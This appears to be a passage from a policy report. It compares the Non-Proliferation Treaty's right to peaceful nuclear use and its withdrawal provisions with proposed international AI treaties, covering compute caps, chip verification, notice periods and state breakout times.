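The order of events shows that the first problem is real. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all started weapons programmes before they began building power reactors. Sweden planned its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for a bomb. By the early 1960s, its officials had concluded that light-water reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense. These reactors came with American inspections, and the energy programme later became one of the reasons Sweden gave up the bomb.

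How often suppliers refuse depends on what a country wants to buy. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) uses the same set of agreements to study why suppliers help some countries and not others, and finds that strategic interests explain much more than concern about proliferation. Miller likewise finds few attempts to stop a country from building power reactors. Miller's examples are Libya and Iran, and only the attempt in Libya succeeded. Attempts to block enrichment and reprocessing were more common, as the American campaigns of the 1970s show. Studies of countries that obtained these technologies therefore leave out some of the states that other governments trusted least.

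The strategic motives that Fuhrmann identifies lead suppliers to favour allies and the enemies of their enemies. This causes a further difficulty, because such countries often border a dangerous rival, which is itself a reason to want a bomb. Researchers can adjust for measurable threats, such as rivalries and past military disputes, but they cannot measure what a country's leaders privately feared or intended.

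No statistical method fully removes these problems, because researchers cannot assign reactors to countries at random. Miller's finding is good evidence that an ordinary energy programme has no large effect on the pursuit of weapons. It is weaker evidence about an unrestricted right, because it comes from a period when the United States watched energy programmes closely, blocked sales and threatened sanctions. Miller attributes the result largely to those policies.

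The studies also do not measure the effect of the treaty right, because every member has it and researchers cannot compare members with and without it. Of the seven countries that Miller counts as acquiring weapons since 1954, only North Korea had joined the treaty first. The other six (China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa) acquired them before joining or without joining.

### Members that stayed, cheated or left

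A comparison of individual members shows more of what happened inside the treaty.

| State | Joined the NPT | Enrichment or reprocessing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1976 | Both, under safeguards | Stayed; no weapons programme |
| Germany | 1975 (West Germany) | Both at different times, under safeguards | Stayed; no weapons programme |
| Brazil | 1998 | Enrichment, begun before it joined | Sought weapons before joining, according to Way's list; stayed |
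| Iraq | 1969 | Secret enrichment programme | Inspectors dismantled it after the 1991 Gulf War; stayed |
| Libya | 1975 | Secret enrichment programme | Gave it up in 2003; stayed |
| North Korea | 1985 | Reprocessing, partly hidden; later secret enrichment | Left in 2003; tested a weapon in 2006 |

Japan has refrained from building nuclear weapons for several reasons. It has an American security guarantee, its public opposes nuclear weapons, and its nuclear industry depends on imported uranium. When North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb because doing so might endanger their plans for reprocessing.

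Germany's record also depends partly on outside pressure. Miller argues that Germany, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Sweden might all have acquired weapons if the United States had not watched them closely and threatened or imposed sanctions. Brazil did its most worrying work outside the treaty, then joined and kept its enrichment plants. Its case is evidence that a state can stop seeking a bomb while keeping the capability.

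Iraq and Libya did not need to leave the treaty to work on a bomb, and staying gave them some cover because leaving would have announced their intentions. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enrichment and acquired the technology largely unnoticed. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and expected that Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, before it could have one. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its work, and the United States and its allies had fought that war mainly for other reasons. Without the war, Iraq might have secretly built a nuclear weapon without ever withdrawing from the treaty.

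North Korea violated the treaty before withdrawing from it. No state has yet complied fully and then withdrawn, which is the route that most worries supporters of the loophole argument. Secret violations have been more common, and a narrower right to peaceful use would do little to stop a government that is willing to break the rules.

### Whether the right makes withdrawal more likely

Nobody can test this claim statistically with one withdrawal, but there are plausible reasons for an effect in either direction.

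A state with separated plutonium has a shorter breakout time than a state with none, so it gains more by leaving the treaty. Enrichment and reprocessing plants also lead to disputes over inspection, and North Korea gave both of its notices of withdrawal during such disputes. Iran's threats to leave likewise follow attacks on its enrichment plants and years of argument over them.

A country with a large civilian programme, however, could lose its reactor fuel and much of its electricity if it left the treaty and ended its safeguards. Miller counts 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes but only 12 that make fuel rods for light-water reactors, and 11 of those 12 belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which expects buyers to accept safeguards. Dependence on foreign fuel has already influenced decisions about weapons. In 1977 most Taiwanese officials at a meeting on American nuclear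 demands said Taiwan had to accept them. They expected nuclear plants to supply half of Taiwan's electricity before long, and the United States controlled the fuel.

North Korea had almost no nuclear trade to lose by withdrawing, because it fuelled its own reactor and was still waiting for foreign ones. Its exit is therefore a poor guide to what Japan or South Korea would do with the same right to withdraw. It is a better guide to the behaviour of a state that has bomb material, feels threatened and depends little on nuclear trade.

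## The cases for and against a right to civilian AI

No known treaty gives states a right to develop or use AI for civilian purposes. China says every country has such a right, and several writers have proposed AI agreements that would give members part of that right. China's claim and these proposals cover different things, so the arguments for and against a right depend on what it would guarantee.

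### Four possible guarantees

Developers train an AI model by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, or train it further for another purpose. Researchers measure training compute, the total number of calculations used in training, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute cap would limit the training compute for any one model.

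A treaty could guarantee the finished product or one of the means of making it. The nuclear counterparts in the table are rough.

| Guarantee | What the state would have | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Access to finished AI services | Use of models that run abroad | Imported electricity |
| Possession of model weights | Its own copy of a model, to run and adapt at home | None |
| Ownership of AI chips | Machines that can run or train many different models | An enrichment plant |
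| Freedom to train below a compute cap | Its own models, and people who know how to make them | Enrichment to a low level |

A state that only buys AI services benefits from AI but learns little about making it, and the supplier can refuse a request or end the service. Model weights have no good nuclear counterpart because anyone who has the file can easily copy it. Chips and training come closest to what Article IV of the NPT protects. Like a reprocessing plant, they have a civilian use but can also be used to make something a treaty might forbid.

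Many governments want more than services and speak of AI sovereignty, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) defines as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, national projects range from computing clusters and home-grown models to legal arrangements for assured access, though few countries can yet do what their strategies describe. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, praised a joint Emirati and Indian supercomputer project because it would let countries develop their own technology "rather than simply licensing them from abroad".

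### Who claims or proposes a right

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes the plainest claim, that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". China also called for open-source AI and opposed barriers in the AI supply chain and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development. Together, these points touch on all four guarantees.

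But "equal rights" is a weaker phrase than the NPT's "inalienable right". A ban on large training runs would respect equal rights if it applied to everyone, whereas an inalienable right would guarantee a minimum that other rules could not take away.

The initiative has no legal force. The United Nations circulated it as a General Assembly document, and China (2025) resubmitted it to a UN commission on science and technology. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions that encourage helping developing countries with AI, one led by the United States and the other by China, but these do not bind members.

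China has since created an organisation to pursue some of these aims. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more soon joined. The members include Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, but not the United States, any European Union country, or North Korea.

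SESEC's summary of the agreement lists aims rather than entitlements, including an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development. WAICO will concentrate on training and joint research, on matching suppliers of AI with users, and on supporting the UN's work. RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, also mentions wider access to AI technologies and services. None of this involves inspection, so WAICO offers something like the exchange of equipment and know-how in Article IV of the NPT, without the treaty's ban or safeguards. WAICO was still settling its leadership in August, and one contributor to a set of assessments from CEIAS, a Central European think tank, judges China's bid to lead AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

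Other proposals offer benefits in return for restraint. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), its members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing the benefits of AI broadly, and jointly restricting the supply of essential inputs to countries that stay out. Hatz also describes "NPT+", a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues that would limit how many states have advanced AI, set norms for its use, and share the benefits with states without it.

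A right obliges others at least not to interfere, whereas holders of a technology who share its benefits can decide what to share and with whom. Article IV of the NPT contains both a right, in its first paragraph, and a promise of exchange, in its second. "Chips for Peace" and "NPT+" mostly resemble the promise of exchange.

### The draft treaty on superintelligence

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a 2025 draft from the website *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the most detailed rules. Its drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Some AI work would remain lawful under international supervision, but only for parties to the treaty. Only parties could own or operate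 AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

| Activity | Rule for a party |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; the treaty's agency may refuse, monitor or pause it |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the agency's council exempts it, for instance for medical technology |
| Holding more than 16 H100 chips, or equivalent, in one cluster | Only in a declared facility under monitoring |
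| Buying AI chips from another party | Normally approved, and tracked |
| Buying equipment to make AI chips | Depends on the risk that the buyer will divert it or leave the treaty |
| Using another party's model | Only with the owner's permission |

These are permissions, not rights. The agency could change the thresholds, and its director could change them immediately for thirty days if delay would endanger security. The agency could also order a party to switch off chips if it could not verify how they were being used. The draft guarantees no access to services or weights.

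The draft is much harder than the NPT on states that stay out. India could build reactors and then bombs without breaking a treaty it had never joined. Under the draft, members would normally refuse AI chips to non-members. A treaty cannot bind a country that has not accepted it, so members would have to rely on withholding supplies and, as a last resort, on the sabotage and military action the draft authorises. Scher and colleagues, whose paper contains a later version of the text, justify going further than the NPT by arguing that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

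### The case for a right

States seldom accept inspectors without getting something in return. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security agreements and found that the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons both offer help with peaceful applications to attract members. They suggest that an AI agreement could do the same. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, says that sharing AI might also appeal to leading countries that want a larger market.

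The Soviet offer of a nuclear power station is the part of the North Korean case that best supports this argument. Moscow apparently held back the final contract until North Korea joined the NPT. But the incentive was a particular power station, not the general right in Article IV, and it secured only a signature, since inspections did not begin until 1992. The episode is therefore better evidence for delivering chips or services after inspections begin than for guaranteeing them to every state that signs.

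Benefits also attract mainly the states that lack them. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China can already make advanced AI, so promising them the right to do so would give them little reason to limit themselves.

A second argument for a right is that it would answer the charge of discrimination. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to see any AI agreement the same way if it locks in one country's lead. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "a handful of countries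 or a handful of companies" could not govern AI (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

The NPT's equal right to peaceful use did not end complaints that the treaty was discriminatory, because five members could still keep their weapons. An AI treaty would be less open to this complaint if its prohibitions applied to every member, as the cap in the superintelligence draft does.

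Even that cap would leave members unequal. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP but does not require anyone to delete them. Countries whose companies had trained the largest models before the treaty took effect could keep using them, while other members would need the owner's permission. Guaranteed access to services would reduce this advantage but would not give every member the means to train a model of the same size.

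The third argument is that a right makes programmes more open, because a government that may lawfully run a large data centre has less reason to hide one. The North Korean case supports this. North Korea was obliged to make its declaration only because it belonged to the NPT, and the inspectors' samples soon cast doubt on that declaration.

However, other governments relaxed in 1985, when North Korea promised inspections, instead of waiting for inspectors to arrive. An AI treaty could avoid this by granting the right to civilian AI only once monitoring begins. The superintelligence draft would give parties 120 days to register their large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities, while the NPT gave North Korea eighteen months or more to arrange inspections. An AI treaty would still need a penalty for missing the deadline, because the NPT had none.

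### The case against a right

Opponents can begin with the chips, because the same ones serve permitted and prohibited purposes. The superintelligence draft rates one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, at 990 trillion operations a second. Suppose that training achieves 40 per cent of this speed. The time a training run takes is then:

time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4)

| Cluster | To reach 10²² FLOP, the limit of free training | To reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap |
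|---|---|---|
| 16 H100 chips | 18 days | 5 years |
| 10,000 H100 chips | 42 minutes | 3 days |

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 of these chips unmonitored. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need five years to reach the cap. A declared data centre with 10,000 chips could work on translation and medical images for years and then pass the cap in three days, using the same kind of machine and little new expertise.

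Nuclear technology leaves more steps between a lawful plant and a forbidden weapon than AI does between a lawful data centre and a forbidden model. A state with separated plutonium still has to build a bomb, whereas the data centre can produce a model above the cap directly. However, a model above the cap is not necessarily dangerous. The drafters set the cap low because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that other regulatory proposals use 10²⁵ FLOP as a first ceiling, above which a model would receive closer scrutiny. The same data centre would need about a month to reach that ceiling.

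This argument relies on the loophole argument's strongest legal point, that an NPT member could lawfully own a reprocessing plant as long as inspectors could account for the material. A right to AI chips would likewise protect the capability and leave inspectors to monitor its use.

A right could also make the rules hard to tighten. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed cap gradually permits more capable models. If the requirement halved every year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would match one of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly. The superintelligence draft also restricts research into more efficient training. But if states had a guaranteed right to train models with up to a certain amount of compute, each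 reduction would take away part of that right, and they could demand compensation.

The United States faced this problem in 1994, when it had to pay for a freeze that the NPT did not require, even though North Korea was breaking its safeguards agreement. A government with a clean record and an explicit right to its chips would have a stronger bargaining position.

The objection is much weaker against a right to AI services. The chips and the weights would stay with the supplier, who could watch for misuse and refuse particular requests. Handing over weights is riskier, because the recipient could retrain a model for a purpose its makers had prohibited, and nobody could be sure of getting every copy back.

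Technical limits might make chips safer to share. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss chips that enforce a ceiling on FLOP, stop working without a renewed licence, or connect only within a fixed group. A state could then have a right to computing power that was difficult to use for a prohibited training run, much as the 1994 deal offered North Korea light-water reactors in place of gas-graphite ones. They concede that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready for use.

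Leaving a right to civilian AI out of a treaty would not stop anyone from buying chips or training models. To do that, opponents of the right would need a prohibition or a refusal to sell, and both have the political drawbacks that defenders of the right want to avoid.

### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Some writers doubt that nuclear history can settle these questions. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on international law, calls the comparison well worn and its limits "obvious". Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and collected the main objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is software, which is hard to detect and changes fast, and private companies play a much larger part in it. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima made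 the destructive power of the atomic bomb clear.

Several of these differences affect the idea of a right. "Civilian AI" covers far more activity than peaceful nuclear energy. Most countries have no nuclear power programme, but almost any country might want AI in its hospitals, schools and factories, so refusing it would do more harm and offend more governments. What is forbidden is also less clear. An explosion shows that a state has a nuclear device, but nobody could safely test whether a model could destroy humanity, which is why the superintelligence draft counts FLOP instead.

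The most important difference is probably in physical evidence. The strongest finding in favour of the NPT is that inspectors used traces of plutonium and americium to expose a false declaration. Copying weights leaves no such residue. The superintelligence draft proposes other evidence, such as measuring a data centre's power and heat and rerunning its declared work elsewhere to see whether the results match. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who thinks that if inspectors focus on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance, inspectors could reduce the problem to one they have handled in nuclear arms control. Sastry and colleagues, also in the review, warn that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

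Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear technology on the grounds that nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, examples of approaches that fail, and evidence that governments once seriously considered very ambitious forms of international control. Hatz argues that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, and that even finding out that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

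This argument is persuasive about concepts but less so about warnings. If AI differs too much from nuclear technology for the NPT's successes to apply to it, the failure of the Baruch Plan may not apply either. Someone who concludes that a nuclear policy would fail for AI has also learned this mostly from studying AI. The review is weak evidence that experts find the comparison useful, because Hatz included only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI.

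The comparison seems to hold best for bargaining between governments. North Korea wanted a benefit before it would join the treaty, complained of unequal treatment, and demanded concessions in exchange for a halt that the rules did not require. None of these moves depended on uranium, so a government negotiating over chips could make them too.

The comparison with the NPT is weakest on how much a right would help a state build the capability. North Korea built Yongbyon largely by itself, so Article IV gave it little it could not have had anyway. Sastry and colleagues emphasise that a few suppliers dominate the production of advanced chips. Most states could not make such chips at home, so a guaranteed right to buy them would give those states far more than the NPT gave North Korea. The suppliers would also have the kind of leverage that Moscow had in 1985, but would lose much of it if they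 promised the chips before inspections began.

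## What a state could keep if it left an AI agreement

When North Korea left the NPT, it kept about 8,000 used fuel rods, the plants that made and separated plutonium, and the engineers who ran them. A state that left an AI agreement would keep chips, data centres, model weights, algorithms and researchers. Foreign governments could control some of these more easily than plutonium, and some hardly at all.

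### Fuel rods, chips and files

The table compares what North Korea held in January 2003 with what the AI state would hold. Here, "disable" means to make something useless without the owner's help.

| Asset | Can outsiders count it? | Can they get it back? | Can they disable it? | Can the owner make more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North Korea: used fuel rods** | Yes, but nobody had measured the plutonium | Only if the owner ships them out | Only by force | Yes, with a year or more in the reactor |
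| **North Korea: reactor and reprocessing plant** | Yes | No, mostly home-built | Only by force | Yes, over several years |
| **North Korea: engineers** | Roughly | No | No | Yes, by training others |
| **AI state: chips** | Yes, if declared | Only if the owner ships them out | By force, or perhaps with built-in locks | No, in most countries |
| **AI state: data centres** | Yes, the large ones | No | Only by force | Yes, in about 4 to 12 months |
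| **AI state: model weights** | No | No | No | Yes, in minutes |
| **AI state: algorithms** | No | No | No | Yes, at once |
| **AI state: researchers** | Roughly | No | No | Yes, by training or hiring |

Chips most resemble the fuel rods. Inspectors can confirm the number and type of chips in a data centre through visits and continuous monitoring, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, members would register the location, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips in every large cluster. They would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. If a member left, the others would have a list no more than three months old.

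That list could still be incomplete. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points to smuggled chips, which leave no sales records, and to military data centres that governments may not want to open to inspectors. A government that expects a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand. Inspectors would face a problem much like the one raised by North Korea's first declaration in 1992, when they could measure only what the country showed them.

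Weights are much harder to control. Barnett calls verifying that a model has been deleted an unsolved problem. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. They fit on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer them in under 15 minutes. Developers train a model on many chips at once and save many intermediate versions, so copies accumulate during normal work. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the model. A finished model is ready to use, whereas North Korea needed a large plant to reprocess its stored fuel before it could use the material in a bomb.

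How much this matters depends on which models exist when the agreement begins. If nobody has trained a dangerous model, the departing state keeps only weights that members were already allowed to use. If a dangerous model already exists, no exit clause can retrieve it. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to restrict training before such models exist. Even harmless weights could give the departing state a head start, because it could train them further. With 100,000 chips of the kind described below, it would take 42 minutes to exceed the draft's limit on such training, 10²³ FLOP.

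The researchers are few enough that other governments could keep track of many of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six companies' publications and allowed for companies that publish no such lists. Their proposed agreement would have officials interview researchers and monitor where they work, and would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. None of this could stop researchers from working for their home government after it left the agreement, but some might emigrate first, and their loss would hurt a country with only a few dozen experts. North Korea had less reason to worry about losing experts this way because it does not let its citizens leave freely.

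### How much warning the others would get

The time a departing state needs for a large training run depends mainly on its chips. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the state has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the speed of an H100), and that training achieves 40 per cent of that speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the cluster's daily output is:

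100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP then takes:

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (3.456 × 10²⁴) ≈ 145 days

Such a run is 500 times the size of the draft treaty's cap. The cluster would pass the cap in about seven hours, too soon for any government to respond, so the example uses a much larger run. Nobody knows what size of run would produce a dangerous model.

If the state obeys the agreement until its notice period ends and only then starts training, the other states' warning time is the notice period plus the length of the training run. The next table gives this total in days for notice periods including the one day that North Korea claimed it had to give in 2003 and the NPT's three months.

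| Chips | Length of run | One day's notice | Three months | Four months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,447 | 1,448 | 1,537 | 1,567 | 1,812 |
| 100,000 | 145 | 146 | 235 | 265 | 510 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 15 | 104 | 134 | 379 |

The UN Security Council took about 1,370 days after North Korea announced its withdrawal to adopt a first binding resolution in response. At that speed, governments would have acted in time only against the state with 10,000 chips. To act in time against the state with 100,000 chips, they would have to be nearly three times as fast with a year's notice and more than nine times as fast with a day's notice.

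These totals also assume that the state waits for the notice period to end before it starts training. If it expels the inspectors and starts training on the day it gives notice, the warning lasts only as long as the training run, whatever notice period the treaty sets. North Korea did not wait either; it cut the seals and sent the inspectors away before it announced its withdrawal.

The real time could be longer than 145 days, because hardware can fail during large training runs and developers usually test their methods on smaller models first. It could also be shorter, because a member could lawfully collect its data and write much of its code before leaving, just as North Korea built its reprocessing plant before it left the treaty, and the member might have more chips than it had declared.

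### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

A fixed cap loosens over time as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years a run of C FLOP does the work of a run of C × gᵗ today. A run at the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP will match today's run of 5 × 10²⁶ when gᵗ reaches 500, which happens after:

t = ln 500 ÷ ln g

Estimates of g differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several. One estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. Scher and colleagues' figure of 3 a year comes from the same research. Another estimate, 3.2 a year with a range of 1.5 to 6.8, is based on the falling price of running open models that achieve the same score on a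 science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one's ability with less training compute. Across these pairs, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable". Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60.

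| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the cap allows the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 6.3 |
| Price of running open models | 3.2 times | 5.3 |
| Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 times | 2.7 |
| Top of Barnett's range | 60 times | 1.5 |

After that many years, a state could train the equivalent of the illustrative model without leaving the agreement. Until then, better algorithms shorten the breakout time. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3, the state with 100,000 chips needs 48 days instead of 145. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar invention would cut the 145 days to 20.

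Some evidence suggests that progress would be slower under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more in larger training runs, so past progress may have depended on the rapid growth of computing power, which a cap would stop. The finding rests partly on extrapolation from smaller experiments. If it is right, it also makes leaving more attractive, because a state that trained at 500 times the cap would benefit from methods that help members little at the permitted scale.

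While a state remains a member, the draft treaty's limits on research could slow this loosening, as could the recalibration that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest. Regulators would recalibrate by lowering the cap whenever a new model reached a given score with less compute than its predecessors. Under either measure, a state that left would keep what its researchers had already learned.

### Four months' notice

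Finke imagines an agreement that caps training compute and includes the NATO countries and China, while some countries with weaker AI industries stay outside. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when members could safely relax the cap. If members could not agree on the organisation's proposals by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

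The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. In Finke's main scenario, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months, and the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve. With a longer notice period, members might still be bound by the cap when the outsider was ready to train. Finke adds that four months is on the short side but not unusual, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study by Koremenos and Nau.

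This reasoning helps members that want to leave for a good reason more than those that stay, who would prefer a long warning. Finke concedes that the period might need to change if construction becomes faster, and that the argument depends on members being unable to reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. If they could watch the world's chips closely, they would know about the outsider long before it was ready, and a longer notice period would do them less harm.

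Four months' notice does little against a state that expels inspectors. With 100,000 chips, it could finish more than four-fifths of the illustrative run before its withdrawal took legal effect, and with a million it could complete the run eight times. It would be violating the agreement throughout, which would give other governments a clear legal complaint but no control over the chips.

A great power would probably worry more about its rival than about the law. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips, so a violation would mainly damage the violator's reputation. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, China could do the same that week, and both would be free to train four months later. This might deter either from leaving, since neither would gain much of a lead. But if one did leave, the agreement would probably collapse, and the race it was meant to prevent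 would begin.

A great power can also stop complying without withdrawing. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, as Wasil and colleagues recount. It gave Western support for Ukraine as its main reason. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but neither could check the other as before. The treaty has since expired. Suspending an AI agreement this way would end inspections without starting a notice period.

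Finke's survey of older treaties includes one safeguard against leaving in a crisis. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, a country at war remains bound until the conflict ends, even if its twelve months' notice has expired. An AI agreement could copy this rule, but governments would be under the greatest pressure to ignore it in wartime.

### Twelve months' notice and no chips

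Article XV of the draft treaty on superintelligence limits what a departing state may keep. The state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also move all its large chip clusters and chip-making machinery to a place the treaty's authorities approve, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues chose twelve months to leave time for this work, and say these duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

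The state would also still face what the draft calls "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to the seizure or bombing of data centres, normally after sanctions and other measures have failed. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006 as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. But the Council acted under the UN Charter and did not authorise force, which weakens the precedent. Members of an AI treaty cannot give themselves new legal powers over a country that has left it. They would have to rely on the Council or on a disputed right to strike first in self-defence.

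Article XV would answer most of the loophole argument if departing states obeyed it. Under a similar rule in the NPT, North Korea would have had to ship out its fuel rods and dismantle its plants before it could lawfully leave. Some proposals for reforming NPT withdrawal had the same aim. A state leaving the AI agreement would still keep its researchers, its algorithms and any copies of weights it hid. It would also keep small sets of chips, since the duty covers only clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s. Those small sets would be far too slow for a large training run but might be enough to run a powerful model.

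The clause depends on cooperation from a government that no longer wants to be a member. Suppose a state with 100,000 chips gives notice, expels the inspectors and starts training that day. It finishes the illustrative run after 145 days, with 220 days of its notice period left. The other members therefore have 145 days' warning, the same as under Finke's clause. They have a better legal case, because the state is openly refusing to surrender its chips and the draft already provides for action against it. That helps only if they are willing to act within those 145 days.

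Article XV would be even harder to apply to a great power. According to Barnett, most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres. If the United States left, it would have to send those chips abroad or destroy them, and it could refuse without much fear of an attack on its territory. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the governing council at first has only two members, the United States and China, and both must agree before inspectors can visit a suspected site. Either could therefore block such a visit to its own territory, though each would also run its own intelligence effort. The website's version has a council of 15 that decides by majority vote, so a great power could not block a visit alone, but it could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

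The clause is so severe that it may also discourage countries from joining. Finke argues that governments are more willing to accept limits if they can see a plausible way out, especially when their view of AI's risks may change quickly. Article XV lets a member leave, but the country's hospitals, banks and factories would lose the chips, as would its military, and few governments could accept that much damage.

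### Chips that other governments can switch off

Scher and colleagues describe three stronger measures that they leave out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's large clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's. Members could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing the chips' licences. Or members could place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if the owner withdrew from the agreement.

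Licences seem likely to work better than switches against a state that expels inspectors, because a chip with an expired licence stops by itself, while a switch needs a working connection or someone on the spot. Either way, the state would have the chips in its own buildings and could take as long as it liked to try to defeat the locks. Barnett writes that monitoring technology still has to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and that it must withstand attacks by governments. Locks would have to meet the same standard.

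If a state's chips were kept abroad, it would lose access to them on the day it left the agreement, without any need for untested locks. It could get them back only with the host's consent or by a military operation. This is similar to removing North Korea's stored fuel early, which the Agreed Framework never achieved. Barnett recommends a similar arrangement for ordinary commerce, in which small buyers rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. A medium-sized country might accept keeping its chips abroad if the host were reliable. The United States and China would be reluctant to put their most valuable computers under another country's control, and each would fear that the other might use a shutdown switch during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

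### No withdrawal clause

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would then apply. A state could always leave with the consent of all the other parties. Without their consent, it could leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to it.

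A state might also justify leaving by citing a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis for their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely example is an outsider coming close to building more advanced AI than the members have.

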